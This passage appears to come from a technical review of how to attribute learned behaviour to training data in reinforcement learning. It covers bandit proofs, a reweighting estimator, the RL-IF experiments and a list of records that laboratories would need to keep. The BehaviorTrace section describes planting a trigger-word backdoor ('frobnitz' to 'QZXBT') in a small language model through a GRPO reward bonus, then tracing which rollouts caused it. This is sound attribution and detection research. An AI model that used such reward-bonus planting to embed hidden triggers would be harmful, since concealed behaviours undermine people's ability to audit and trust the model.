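Rege proves that the two effects can even have opposite signs, using a learner that chooses between two options, called arms. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. Let p be the learner's probability of choosing arm 1, and η its learning rate. If the learner chooses arm 1 and gets a reward, it adds η/p to the log-odds of p. If it chooses arm 0 and gets a reward, it subtracts η/(1 − p). Without a reward, p stays the same.

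The learner starts at p = 1/4 with η = (ln 3)/4, chooses arm 1 and receives a reward of 1. The log-odds rise by ln 3, from −ln 3 to 0, so p becomes 1/2. In the second round, arm 1 always gives a reward. The proof covers a range of values in which η is greater than 1 and arm 0 nearly always gives a reward. This example uses η = 1.5 and a probability of 0.95 for arm 0. The outcome is p after the second round.

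| Second round | Final p with first update | Final p without it | Probability with first update | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays | 0.953 | 0.993 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Arm 0 pays | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.475 | 0.713 |
| Arm 0 doesn't pay | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.038 |

With the first update, the average final p is 0.511. Without it, the average is 0.288 if the altered learner makes its own second choice, so the update increased the learner's preference for arm 1 by 0.223. Replay also removes the update but keeps the original probabilities of the second-round events. This gives 0.523, which makes it look as if the update slightly reduced that preference.

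The signs differ because the rule makes larger changes after unlikely choices. A learner that chooses arm 1 at p = 1/4 makes a larger update than one that chooses it at p = 1/2, and ends slightly higher. Replay accounts for this larger update but not for the learner choosing arm 1 half as often. For a very small change in weight, Rege's formulas give −0.017 per unit of weight for replay and +0.225 for intervention.

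(Rege's informal explanation describes a zero reward that steers the learner towards the better arm. Under this rule a zero reward changes nothing, and the proof itself uses a reward of 1.)

### Why replay records aren't enough

Rege proves that the interventional effect cannot, in general, be calculated from replays, however complete the set of replays is. The proof uses a family of processes that differ only in a number γ.

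After the first round, the learner's state is 0, or ε if the weight of the first update changes by ε. The second round then produces a 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−γ × state)),

and otherwise a 0. The final outcome is simply this second value.

The state is 0 in every actual run, so the probability of a 1 is one half for any γ. Replay holds the second value fixed, so the replay effect is always zero. Neither the probability of any possible continuation nor its replayed outcome at any possible weight depends on γ, so we could not determine γ even if we knew all of them.

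The interventional effect depends on γ. Removing the first update changes the state to −1, which lowers the probability of a 1 from 0.50 to 0.12 if γ = 2 and raises it to 0.88 if γ = −2. Running the altered learner would distinguish these two cases, but collecting more logged runs would not, because they all enter the second round in the same state.

For the bridge feature, the second value could be whether the next batch contains a bridge story, with φ equal to 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem shows that replay information is insufficient for some processes, but it may be sufficient for others.

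### When reweighting works

Rege also describes a class of processes in which logged data are enough. Each round consists of a context, an action and a reward, which for a language model could be a prompt, an answer and a score. The learner's current state affects only the choice of action, through known probabilities. Prompts and scores may depend on the recorded history, but the weights affect them only through that history.

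In this class, removing an update changes the probability of a continuation only by changing the probabilities of its answers. Dividing the altered probability of the continuation by the original one cancels the prompts and scores, leaving

weight of a continuation = product of (altered probability of each answer / original probability of that answer).

Averaging the replayed outcomes with these weights gives the interventional result. In the bandit example, removing the first update changes the probability of choosing arm 1 from 0.50 to 0.25, so continuations with arm 1 get a weight of 0.5. Those with arm 0 get 0.75/0.50 = 1.5. The weighted average of the replayed outcomes is

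0.500 × 0.5 × 0.993 + 0.475 × 1.5 × 0.043 + 0.025 × 1.5 × 0.250 ≈ 0.288,

the same as letting the altered learner choose for itself. An analyst could calculate this from enough logged rounds without knowing how often each arm pays.

The method requires the exact update rule and the answer probabilities. It also requires overlap, meaning that any continuation the altered learner could produce must have some chance of occurring in the original process. A sampler that always excludes unlikely words may violate this, because the altered model could produce an answer that was excluded for the original. Finally, the analyst must be able to determine the outcome for the altered learner. This is easier for a representation than for average reward, because φ depends only on the weights and fixed test inputs, while average reward also depends on the environment.

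Identification fails if prompts or scores depend in some unknown way on the model being trained. Rege proves this with the same construction, treating the second value as a prompt or a score. This could happen if a lab selects prompts by testing the current model's weaknesses without recording the selection rule, or if the model scores its own answers in a way nobody can reproduce.

Even when the effect is identifiable, it can be hard to estimate. The formula averages over many continuations of the same history, but a laboratory usually has only one. The laboratory could produce more by training several times from a saved checkpoint, but then it could also run the altered model directly. Reweighting mainly avoids collecting new answers and scores, since the analyst still has to train the altered learner on every recorded continuation.

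The weights can also become extreme. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 1,000 tokens, a standard approximation implies that 100,000 weighted continuations give about as much precision as five unweighted ones.

### How much do the changed data matter?

The sign reversal in the bandit example depends on a large learning rate. For this type of bandit, Rege proves a bound on the difference between the interventional and expected replay effects, provided the learner's probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. The bound shrinks with the square of the learning rate but grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds. If p stays between 0.1 and 0.9 for 1,000 further rounds at a learning rate of 0.001, the bound is 62.5. The replay effect is at most 0.0025 under the same conditions, so the bound is too loose to be useful for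 long runs.

Experiments give more direct evidence. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) extended unrolled influence estimation to PPO by adding a term for the changed data. A sampled answer has no useful gradient, so they used the gradient of its log-probability.

The estimates were tested on two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. The tests removed random sets of 4,096 records and retrained over two rounds, with the altered robot collecting new data. For Ant, the linear datamodeling score was 0.191 without the extra term and 0.192 with it. For HalfCheetah, it was 0.218 either way. Gradient tracing scored 0.055 for Ant and 0.138 for HalfCheetah.

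In FrozenLake, a small navigation game, the correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing single records was 0.687 with the extra term and 0.461 without it. The lower figure has a standard error of 0.161, so the improvement is uncertain. But a larger gap here than for the robots would fit Rege's result, since the learning rate was 50 times as high.

The changed data may matter more over longer periods than in these two-round tests. In a simulated lunar landing task, Liu and colleagues also found training records that seemed harmful after one round but helped over several. All these tests measured the learner's actions or reward, so they don't show how changed data affect an internal feature.

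### BehaviorTrace

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether gradient methods can find the source of a behaviour planted during reinforcement learning. A rollout here is one answer the model generates during training. The study introduces BehaviorTrace, a set of tools and controls for such tests.

Nautiyal first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ten examples that linked the invented word "frobnitz" to "QZXBT". The model then went through 1,000 steps of group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the answers were eligible for a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". The answers that received the bonus are the known source that an attribution method should find. The models trained with three different seeds produced "QZXBT" on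 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts.

In an earlier, similar experiment, removing the boosted rollouts and retraining lowered this rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points with the three seeds, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect. This is good evidence that the boosted rollouts mattered as a group. But Nautiyal doesn't say whether the retrained models generated new answers in later rounds, so these figures could be replay or interventional effects.

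In the table, precision is the share of the top N ranked rollouts that were boosted, where N is the total number of boosted rollouts. The last two rows give the probability that a method ranks an answer with the trigger word above one from the same group without it, where guessing would give 0.5. Both rows are calculated after adjusting for each answer's fluency, as measured by the model.

| Measure | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
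|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, gradient similarity | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Precision, gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Precision expected by chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Ranking within groups, gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Ranking within groups, gradient size | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

Gradient similarity was more than four times as precise as chance, but so was gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour. GRPO makes no update when all answers in a group receive the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, so both methods mostly identified the steps that updated the model. Among the early steps with an update, every method was within about 0.03 of chance. In this test all rollouts in a step shared one gradient, so no method could have distinguished between rollouts from the same step.

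Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each rollout. The training logs contained only hashes, short codes that can't be converted back into text, so Nautiyal had to generate new answers from a saved checkpoint. Because the model was never trained on these answers, the test can show whether a method recognises answers with the planted word, but not whether it finds the answers that taught the model to use that word.

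Even recognition was unreliable. At that checkpoint, 82% to 93% of answers contained the word, so an answer without it was unusual. Before the adjustment for fluency, the model's average log probability for an answer worked at least as well as any gradient method. After the adjustment, the results varied between seeds, and the score for gradient direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526 on a new set of answers from the seed-1 checkpoint.

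Gradients of the trigger word alone gave a more consistent result. With all three seeds, their cosine similarity to a target built from the word in the model's real answers was positive (0.230, 0.114 and 0.295), while their similarity to a target from an artificial answer was close to zero or negative. Attribution to short passages may therefore work better than attribution to whole answers. But the study used one small model and one invented word, and a behaviour such as flattery has no single word to trace.

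### Which records would a laboratory need?

Hu and colleagues note that each PPO record already contains the state, the action, its reward and its log probability, along with estimates of how good the state and action were. To use reweighting later, a laboratory would have to keep these records and add others:

- the full text of every prompt and answer, including answers that a filter discarded, and their scores
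- the probability of each answer under the model that generated it, and the sampling settings
- saved weights and optimiser states, with the code, random seeds and data order needed to repeat every update
- which answers each update used, and with what weight
- the rules for choosing prompts and filtering answers, and the exact version of the reward model
- for text reused in later training, which model wrote it and how the laboratory selected it.

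The saved weights also let researchers measure φ at each stage, including for features nobody had thought of during training. But complete records cannot make up for missing overlap or show how unrecorded influences would have responded to a different model.

Randomisation can avoid the second problem. Suppose a laboratory repeatedly continues training from the same checkpoint, each time choosing at random whether a certain group of answers updates the model. If each resulting model then generates its own later data, the average difference in φ between the two sets of runs estimates the group's interventional effect. The laboratory wouldn't need to know how prompts and rewards change depending on the model, because those changes would happen during the runs.
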